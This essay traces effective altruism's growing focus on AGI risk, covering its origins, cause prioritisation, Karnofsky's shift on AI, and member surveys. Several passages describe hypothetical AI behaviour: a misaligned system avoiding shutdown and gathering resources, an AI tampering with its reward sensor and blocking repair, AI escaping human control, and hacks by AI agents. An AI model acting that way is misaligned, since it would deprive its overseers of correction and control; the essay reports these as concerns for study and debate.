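# Effective altruism's concern with artificial general intelligence and how outsiders have seen it

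## What is effective altruism, and what does it fear from AGI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009, among philosophers and students who gave money to fight poverty and disease in poor countries. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas. They work on malaria, factory farming, pandemics and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Many of EA's leaders and funders think AGI could end in catastrophe, and that belief has made the movement famous well outside the charity world.

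### Origins and definition

The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, traces the movement's inspiration to an essay he wrote 54 years earlier. In it, he imagined someone walking past a child who is drowning in a shallow pond. Surely the passer-by should wade in, even if it means losing a pair of shoes. Singer argues that people in rich countries do the same as walking past when they don't pay for malaria nets or food supplements that would save children's lives elsewhere, because the distance to the child makes no moral difference.

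Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, acted on such ideas in 2009 when he decided to give away a large part of his income. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income, for life, to the charities they believe do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can's *Our history* reports that after one year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million in total. Its *A powerful community of effective givers* reports that by mid-2026, 11,028 people from 118 countries had signed the pledge, and that they and a smaller group on trial pledges had given $370 million.

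The name "effective altruism" came two years after the pledge. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and the two organisations needed a shared legal body to hire staff. Seventeen people voted on its name, on 3 December 2011 according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, though some of those involved had preferred "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism". The founders did not intend the Centre to have any public presence, but the phrase spread, and people who had jokingly gone by "super-hardcore do-gooders" came to be called effective altruists.

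MacAskill defines EA as an intellectual project and a practical one. The first uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and the second acts on the answers. As a working assumption, "the good" means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. Formally, if two possible worlds contain the same finite set of people, and each person in one has a counterpart in the other with the same level of wellbeing, the two worlds are equally good. For example, a world where Ana has a wellbeing of 9 and Ben has 4 is as good as one where Ana has 4 and Ben has 9. A donor in London who accepts this has no reason in principle to favour a child in London over a child in Lagos. The condition covers only worlds with the same people in them, so it leaves open how to value people whose existence depends on present choices.

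The definition doesn't require anyone to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted it to leave out any requirement of sacrifice. Yet in a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5% thought of EA as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. MacAskill warns that the 2017 numbers are only suggestive because anyone could choose to take the survey. Still, the definition seems much less demanding than the outlook of many effective altruists. EA's defenders tend to describe a question that anyone might ask, while its critics tend to describe a community with convictions and money, and both are describing something real.

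That community has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Members donate, start organisations, and choose careers for their effect on the world. Some have gone into research or politics, and others into finance so they can give away what they earn. Much of the giving follows the advice of GiveWell, which searches for the charities with the best evidence behind them. More than 150,000 donors have sent over $2 billion to its recommended charities, saving an estimated 340,000 lives. GiveWell's research suggests that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, whereas governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one.

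*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community. About 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.

### Choosing between problems

Most donors start from a problem that has touched them, then look for a good charity working on it. Effective altruists try to compare problems, such as malaria and pandemics, to decide where effort does the most good. They call this cause prioritisation. Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked funder, has built its giving around it. The funder was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Under its former name, it described the choice of focus areas as the most important one a philanthropist makes. It explained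 in Stanford Social Innovation Review that some problems offer systematically more cost-effective opportunities than others. A well-run programme on a crowded problem may therefore achieve less than a middling programme on a better-chosen one.

The comparison uses three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention others give the problem, and Coefficient Giving looks in particular at what other major philanthropists are doing. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to make significant progress.

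Lead poisoning shows how this works. Lead gets into children's bodies from paint, spices and other products, and harms their developing brains even at low levels. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* estimates that lead exposure causes 1.5 million deaths a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Another of the funder's pages, *Lead exposure poses a critical health challenge*, puts the figure at around 1 million, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, puts it at more than 1.6 million. The problem is important by any of these estimates. It was also badly neglected. Before 2024, philanthropists were spending around $15 million a year on it according to Coefficient Giving, or $11 million according to the think tank. That is between $7 and $15 per death, and less than 1% of the funding for diseases with a similar burden, such as malaria and tuberculosis. The problem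 also looked tractable, since governments can ban lead in paint and enforce the ban. In 2024 Coefficient Giving and other donors launched a fund to address it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund*, the fund's first-year grants more than tripled the world's philanthropic spending on lead.

The method works best in cases like this one, where the estimates of deaths differ by more than half but the gap in funding is so much larger that the disagreement hardly matters.

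The neglectedness criterion leads effective altruists away from famous problems, where they reason that others have already taken the best opportunities. They therefore often settle on issues that look obscure or exaggerated to everyone else, as *Effective altruism in depth* acknowledges. But people may also neglect a problem because it isn't worth working on. Only the other two criteria can distinguish these cases, and importance is very hard to measure for some problems.

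### The worry about AGI

Definitions of AGI vary, which affects how near it seems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, use a stricter definition, an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed millions of people but allowed a full recovery would not qualify. AGI risk is a broader term for the danger that AGI, or a more capable system, causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it, or it gives a few people extreme power. Alignment is the technical problem of getting AI systems to keep furthering human values even when they match or exceed human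 abilities.

Effective altruists worry about AGI because the leading AI companies are trying to build systems as good as people, or better, at everything, and nobody has a dependable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. People might not be able to stop it, and humanity would then have as little say over its future as chimpanzees have over theirs. An obedient system would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled it could gain enormous power.

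The argument requires only that a misaligned AI be indifferent to humanity, not malicious. Singer describes a misaligned AI as one with a propensity to want to destroy humanity, which is a stronger condition than necessary.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists count the loss of all future generations as well as the deaths of everyone alive, so to them even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a great deal. Even without longtermism, ordinary concern for people alive now is reason enough to fear AGI if there is a serious chance that it will cause a catastrophe in their lifetimes.

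The movement also considers the problem neglected, counting a few thousand researchers who work on alignment and hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, who work on making AI more powerful. The problem's importance is harder to estimate than that of lead, because epidemiologists can use blood tests and health records to estimate deaths from lead, but no such data exist for a catastrophe that has not happened. MacAskill says that randomised trials cannot directly answer questions such as how likely humans are to go extinct in the next two centuries. The case for worrying about AGI therefore has to rest on theoretical argument, forecasts and the behaviour of present systems. Singer holds that recent hacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have borne out the movement's old warnings. The hacks do support the claim that AI systems will not always do what their makers want, but they fall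 far short of showing that humans will permanently lose control, and much of the disagreement about AGI risk is over whether the first problem would lead to the second.

### EA, the rationalists, AI safety and the labs

Critics and journalists often fail to distinguish EA from three related movements. The four are easy to confuse because they share many people and much of their funding, but they have different aims.

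The rationalists are an online community that formed in the late 2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong. They share an interest in reasoning better, and being a rationalist doesn't require giving to charity. They were discussing AGI before EA existed. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to hasten AGI, and in 2005 it turned to countering the risks.

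AI safety is a field of research and policy that works to prevent severe harm from AI. Its technical side studies how models work and fail, and its policy side deals with issues such as independent audits and export controls on chips. AI ethics is a different field that shares some interests with AI safety but is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. EA money and volunteers did a lot to build AI safety, but many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no interest in EA. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who has been around EA since 2017, sees AI safety becoming a separate movement. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety".

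The frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and investors, and they also employ many safety researchers. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gravitated to these labs out of both hope and fear about the technology.

The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* counts Yudkowsky among EA's leaders, though he is better described as the central figure of the rationalists and a founder of AI safety. The mistake is understandable, since he wrote of an "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the vote in Oxford. He also introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Yudkowsky now wants advanced AI development to stop until a technical solution is in sight, and he and Nate Soares argued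 for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Olvera points out that MacAskill, who co-founded EA, found the book and its arguments disappointing.

Holden Karnofsky belongs to three of the groups. He is a leading proponent of EA who ran Open Philanthropy and developed its grants on AI risk. He now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. Campos and Schiff place Karnofsky in a camp that expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem hard but manageable. It makes sense to work closely with the companies on those assumptions, but on Yudkowsky's the companies are the source of the danger. People in AI safety still argue over which is right,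 so whether someone supports the labs doesn't reliably show whether they fear AGI.

### The outsiders

People outside these circles learned of the concern in different ways. Policy and security professionals met it in their work, as claims about a technology they were supposed to govern or buy. Academics had been criticising EA on other grounds for years. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) wrote about it in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* as a programme for rationalising charitable giving.

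Knowledge of effective altruism has little influence on the public's view of AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

EA's loudest opponents at present are political. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and other Trump administration officials joined in. There is also hostility from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's elite of taking up the movement to justify hoarding wealth. Other people think advanced AI may well be as dangerous as effective altruists believe, but want nothing to do with effective altruism.

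## How did a movement known for malaria nets come to worry about AGI?

The worry about AGI is older than effective altruism. A few people in California and Oxford had developed the argument for it by the mid-2000s, and they were talking to the founders of EA's charities before the movement had a name. Some of those founders found the argument convincing early on. Holden Karnofsky did not at first, and his later change of mind mattered more than anyone else's because he ran what became the movement's largest fund.

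### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005. Campos and Schiff attribute this to its staff realising that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do enormous harm and might even cause extinction. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study all kinds of existential risk. Both institutes had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome people's present physical and mental limits. Critics faulted both institutes because only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research.

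Bostrom had already supplied a moral argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", where he estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the reachable universe. On his most conservative estimate, quoted in Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, every second of delay forgoes 100 trillion possible lives. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should above all minimise existential risk, and that safety matters more than the speed of technological development, because humanity could not settle the universe if it went extinct first.

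Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was writing mostly about how to reason well, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and from 2009 on LessWrong. LessWrong took up charity in earnest only in 2010, with an article on giving generously and a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Karnofsky met people from this circle in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that altruism did not seem to be their central concern. But two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, had unusual ideas about doing as much good as possible and pointed him to Bostrom. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, they seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

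### The arithmetic and its weak point

The argument can be made using the movement's usual measure, the cost of saving a life. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $1 billion cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.0001), at $1,250 per life. Saving a life with bednets costs roughly $5,000, so preventing extinction looks four times as cost-effective.

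Now suppose the same money cuts the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points. It then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, and bednets save 25 times as many lives per dollar. The two options are equally cost-effective if the money cuts the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Lives counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
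|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 8 billion | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 percentage points | 8 billion | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8 billion | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 800 billion | 800,000 | $1,250 |

Nobody can measure whether $1 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000 or one in a million, and if humanity survives, nobody will learn whether the money helped. Any estimate also multiplies two guesses, the chance of catastrophe and the share of that chance the money would remove. Someone who guesses 10% and a thousandth gets a cut of one in 10,000. Someone who guesses 1% and a ten-thousandth gets one in a million. They differ by a factor of ten on each guess, which seems small in a subject this uncertain, but their estimates of the cost of saving a life differ by a factor of 100.

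The last row of the table also counts future people. If extinction would prevent hundreds of billions of people from ever living, so that 800 billion lives are at stake, even the tiny cut in risk costs only $1,250 per life. With numbers like Bostrom's, almost any cut is large enough. Longtermism therefore makes the size of the change in risk matter much less, but it matters as much as ever whether the work lowers the risk or raises it, because counting future people also multiplies the harm of raising it. Ian Turner, a commenter on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the end of life.

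Some early enthusiasts noticed that the arithmetic led to absurd conclusions. *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, pointed out that the figures, taken at face value, implied that society should spend more than its entire economy on preventing extinction. The post's answer was that each extra dollar would eventually achieve less. That is surely true, but it doesn't tell a donor how much the next dollar achieves now.

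The best early argument over this took place in the comments under GiveWell's post, between Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later helped launch the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead calculated that a 1% cut in existential risk would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive. He compared giving to voting in some American swing states, where a voter has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election and it still isn't foolish to vote. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by 1% would lower the risk by one in a billion on average. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do that much.

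A one-in-a-billion chance of saving the 7 billion people then alive would save seven lives on average. A donor who gave $200,000 over a career to a charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 40. On Beckstead's own guess, then, bednets save far more lives unless future people count. He argued only that donating for the one-in-a-billion chance wouldn't be absurd, and he allowed that other uses of the money might do more good.

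Karnofsky replied that he didn't object to low probabilities as such, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the number. But he refused to invest when he had no sense of the probability at all, only a story with enormous stakes. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth paying for. Beckstead objected that people can often set a floor under a probability they can't pin down. For example, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand.

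The reply is good, but it sets a minimum probability for the danger, when Karnofsky's doubt was about the remedy. Beckstead could say with some confidence that various existential risks were more likely than one in a million, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to reduce them. Karnofsky could not place the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

### A sceptic and a sympathiser in 2012

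Even in 2010 Karnofsky thought AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to send money. GiveWell's readers kept asking about it, and in 2011 Karnofsky debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. On 11 May 2012 he posted his full critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

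Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, argued that the institute's plan was itself dangerous. The institute wanted to work out a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want, and build a hugely powerful AI to pursue it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design and found no fault. He argued that a small error would be fatal and that nobody could experiment first.

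He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, and contrasted it with an agent, which works out the best action and then carries it out. Almost all existing software ran as a tool, so he questioned the assumption that AGI would be an agent. A tool might even help people make agents safe. He thought the institute's scenario required AI to leap suddenly to general intelligence. He also gave odds of over 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant.

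Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would probably increase that risk. Yet he called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause for philanthropists and said that GiveWell would look into it further.

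Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely accepted the criticism, saying that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had failed to answer in clear writing. Yudkowsky conceded more about management than about theory. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that a powerful tool going wrong would look much like an agent going wrong, and that a safe tool isn't much easier to design than a safe agent. A systems administrator argued that when a program answers questions reliably, people give it the power to act because they are tired of doing the work themselves. Software companies have since given chatbots similar power to act.

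William MacAskill was already more sympathetic. In June 2012 he wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and then often came to accept the arguments about existential risk. That November, in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, he asked LessWrong's readers to support his two charities. Giving What We Can focused on global poverty, he explained, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause that might have a high impact. In a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 34% (about nine people) planned to donate to reducing existential risk and 61% (about 16) to fighting poverty.

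One reader worried that saving people from malaria might do more harm than good, because they would eat factory-farmed meat. MacAskill answered that most of the benefit of saving a life comes from speeding up technological progress slightly, and that this far outweighs the harm to animals. He added, in a parenthetical remark that a critic later made famous, that for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, relieving global poverty is "dwarfed by existential risk mitigation".

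### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's scepticism had always rested partly on what he thought experts believed. He felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas himself, so he looked for expert endorsements. He found few, and supposed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down. He guessed that one of these objections was the difference between tools and agents.

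In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues had no interest in the institute's arguments or avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have a refutation. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how an AI that surpassed humans might escape their control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute in clearer prose. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received a great deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's values with human ones was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools.

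In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. The letter's wording was broad, so Karnofsky didn't read it as an endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the conference convinced him that the hidden objections he had imagined didn't exist. He concluded that AGI risk had no experts in the usual sense, because no academic field covered it.

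This was a sound reason to stop treating the experts' silence as a refutation, but it was not evidence that AGI would be dangerous. His reason for believing that was more technical and came from his growing knowledge of deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning produces systems whose workings are hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, which seemed to him to make agents easier to build than tools. Both points counted directly against his 2012 position.

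Outsiders could also see the change by this time. In the summer of 2015 EA Global, the movement's main conference, met at Google's campus in California, with Musk and Bostrom on a panel about AI. Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, reported for Vox that a movement once mostly about global poverty was increasingly about preventing an AI apocalypse, and he came away worried. He objected that nobody could tell whether a donation cut the risk by a tiny amount, which would make it a brilliant gift, or by an amount many orders of magnitude smaller, which would make it a waste. Karnofsky had raised much the same problem with Beckstead five years earlier.

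By then Karnofsky no longer thought that the case depended on tiny probabilities. He had come to know staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, who generally gave positive reasons for thinking their key scenarios fairly likely, sometimes meaning at least 1% and sometimes at least 10%. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, would make AI a major priority that year. He used the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%, but he also wrote that it was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

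In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky made the case using the fund's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, since work on such a distant technology could easily be futile, but he now saw technical problems that researchers could start on. For example, an AI that learns by maximising a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to stop anyone from repairing it, because this would meet the goal its designers had specified even though it wasn't what they wanted.

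Karnofsky expressed many doubts in the announcement. He thought a catastrophic accident was likely enough to matter given the stakes, but not very likely. He warned that publicity about the danger could mislead the press and provoke bad regulation, and he expected AI to do more good than harm. The initial commitment was mainly senior staff time, because he wasn't sure there would be much to fund.

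In September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he used to see AI risk as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community" and now saw it as an important issue that the community had recognized early. It helped that his view of philanthropy had also changed. When he started GiveWell, he relied mostly on feedback, where a charity tries something, sees how it goes and adjusts. After studying the history of philanthropy, he decided that foundations had often succeeded through foresight alone. Open Philanthropy therefore became willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if success would be important enough. Quillette objects that nobody can hold such a funder to account, because there is so little evidence to show whether money spent on existential risk has worked. The objection is fair, and GiveWell was founded to impose that kind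 of accountability on charities.

Karnofsky also raised the possibility that a change of friends had influenced his views. He shared a house with Beckstead, his opponent in 2010, who had since joined Open Philanthropy. He thought this was a relatively minor factor, though few people are good at judging how much their housemates influence them.

### Leaders or members?

The same year, 80,000 Hours named AI risk the world's most pressing problem. One member, who had pledged to give in 2014 and then drifted away, returned in 2017 to find the movement two or three times bigger and much more focused on existential risk. Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, on existential risk, in 2020, and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his case for longtermism, in 2022. By then, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had announced a large fund for long-term causes. *EA is more than longtermism* expressed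 concern that the movement now looked like billionaires handing out money to protect the distant future.

In *What's the social historical story of EA's longtermist turn*, the returning member asked other effective altruists who had led the change. One replied that it had clearly come from the leaders. According to this reply, a minority of ordinary members from LessWrong had always put AI first, but this view was much more common at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and from about 2015 its supporters won over other leaders one by one. This is a single recollection from someone who lived far from the centre of events and had stopped following them closely, but it fits the dates. Ord had been concerned from the beginning, MacAskill was sympathetic by 2012, and Karnofsky announced his conversion in 2016.

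There is also good evidence that donors and ordinary members pushed the movement in this direction, and much of it is earlier. Donors were asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute by 2010, when Karnofsky was still turning them away. About a third of the 80,000 Hours members in MacAskill's small survey had chosen existential risk four years before the movement's main funder did. According to *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup*, a participant in an early call between LessWrong members said he was confused about whether to focus on existential risk or on causes such as the Against Malaria Foundation. In 2013 Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) complained in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* that the community saw reducing existential risk as "cool and high status", but not fighting poverty. Saving a life with bednets, which he priced at $2,500, seemed boring compared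 with a chance to save the world.

LessWrong's members kept discussing the question while most of the money and publicity went to poverty. Their arguments did not persuade Karnofsky, who heard them for years and published a long rejection. He changed his mind when AI researchers outside their circle took Bostrom seriously. A few leaders decided to shift the funding, and the money allowed a minority view to grow.

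### The "bait-and-switch" charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that AI was the movement's real purpose from the first day, and that its founders used global poverty to attract donors and recruits whom they meant to convert later. The charge draws on research by Mollie Gleiberman at the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) distinguishes a public-facing EA, concerned with poverty, from a core EA concerned with AI and existential risk. In Gleiberman's view, the core's agenda was there from the start, "hidden in plain sight". A companion paper, *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better*, goes further and calls EA a Trojan horse for transhumanism.

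Some of Weiss-Blatt's evidence is damaging. In 2011 a Felicifia user whom Weiss-Blatt identifies as an influential figure in Giving What We Can discussed the careers project that became 80,000 Hours. The user approved of how the project would talk about "lives saved" in public but "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of EA only to the extent that it eventually drew more people into "the actual plot", and in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist blogger who supported work on AI risk, agreed that year that people should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said his fundraising group put long-term causes first but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

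These remarks show that several influential people wanted to use global poverty to recruit people, but not that the founders had agreed on a plan. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI, not the charities that MacAskill and Ord started, and plenty of people disagreed with him. Alexander was answering members who wanted the movement to distance itself entirely from AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, doubted in 2016 that malaria nets should be the movement's public face, and suggested talking more about causes between those nets and AI, such as biosecurity. Weiss-Blatt's closing section quotes MacAskill's remark about poverty being "dwarfed" but omits the "if" before it. The full sentence still shows where his sympathies lay, but he was settling an argument about meat rather than laying out a strategy.

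Karnofsky's record is the biggest problem for the theory that there was a plan to channel the movement's money into AI. Such a plan would have needed his support, because he came to direct most of that money, but in 2012 he was publicly advising donors not to give to the main organisation working on AI risk. He later explained at length, under his own name, why he had changed his mind, and effective altruists can reasonably reply that he did so openly.

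The movement also included the subject in its introductory material. The *EA Handbook* of 2015 had a chapter on preventing human extinction by Peter Singer, Beckstead and Matt Wage, and the handbook listed MIRI alongside GiveWell among the movement's organisations. Donations to malaria charities paid for work on malaria, and Weiss-Blatt gives no example of that money going to AI research instead.

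Recruits have a better complaint than donors. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, found that the public material emphasised poverty while the core members were thinking a lot about the far future. He was happy with their priorities but described the arrangement, with some exaggeration, as "somewhat resembling a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, a community organiser, wrote in 2020 that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, and thought it more important to get a few people all the way through than to move everyone one stage along. The movement's 2017 survey found that newcomers typically came for poverty relief and took up other causes later, which could happen whether good arguments had persuaded them or someone had steered them.

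A 2019 guide to talking about EA warned that a person who came for proven work on poverty could feel misled at an event devoted mostly to speculative research, and it advised members to mention a wide range of causes from the start. Alice Crary, a critic of the movement, describes a change in EA's focus rather than an attempt to hide it. Crary (2024) says that EA began with an important public focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering and then lost it. Crary (2026) traces longtermism back to the transhumanism of 1990s Silicon Valley, which is consistent with her earlier account because EA could have adopted an older idea later.

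By 2022, the movement's leaders were promoting their views openly. That September, Salon (2022) complained that longtermists were "working overtime to sell longtermism to the broader public".

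## How much of effective altruism is now about AGI?

AI is only part of effective altruism by any measure, but how large a part depends heavily on what one counts. Members rate AI risk about as highly as global health and poverty. Global health received roughly half of the movement's money in 2025, while AI and all other catastrophic risks together received about 30%. The largest funder and the main careers organisation have moved much further towards AI than members have.

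### What members say

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has tracked members' views on causes since 2015. Respondents rate how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to top priority. In 2015 global health and poverty was the clear favourite. AI risk's rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and by 2024 the two causes were rated equally, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*.

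About 1,850 people rated the causes that year. Around 70% placed AI risk at or near the top, and about as many did the same for global health. Slightly more people made AI risk a top priority (35%) than global health (30%). Biosecurity came close behind, and animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time, with 21% making it a top priority. Climate change and mental health came last, though at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for them.

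Part of the shift comes from members changing their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards protecting the long-term future.

Respondents to the *EA Survey* still select themselves, and there are fewer of them. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024, so some of the apparent change since 2022 could come from who stopped answering.

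Committed members care more about AI than casual ones do. Pedersen and Moss asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. Those who felt highly or considerably engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Everyone else gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Engagement predicted these choices better than age, sex or ethnicity did, though men put slightly more into longtermist causes.

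The averages for the whole sample were about 35% and 37%, which implies that a little over half of the respondents were in the engaged group. The engaged share is probably much lower among the tens of thousands of people who apply EA's ideas. If so, the survey overstates how highly the movement as a whole ranks AI. There is some dispute about the pattern itself. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a sample of almost entirely highly engaged members, whose answers did not show the expected preference for longtermist causes.

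Support for longtermism has not risen along with concern about AI. Respondents were split over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and average agreement fell by about a tenth of a point between 2022 and 2024. Perhaps more members now worry about what AI could do to people already alive. But the two views are still correlated, as people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as those who didn't.

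The movement's leaders wanted more of its resources to go to AI well before most members did. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports a survey from a 2020 gathering of leaders, who would ideally have given 28% of EA's money and labour to AI and 9% to global poverty. At the time, AI received about 13% and global poverty about 30%. The event had unusually many staff from longtermist organisations, which may have skewed the answers, but a 2019 survey of leaders had produced very similar ones.

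### Where the money goes

80,000 Hours also estimated how EA's donors spent their money in 2019. Of $416 million, $185 million went to global health, $55 million to farm animals and $40 million to AI. With AI at 10%, the organisation thought it unfair to say that AI dominated the movement.

The total has since grown almost fivefold. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated it at about $2 billion for 2025 and gave a rough breakdown by cause.

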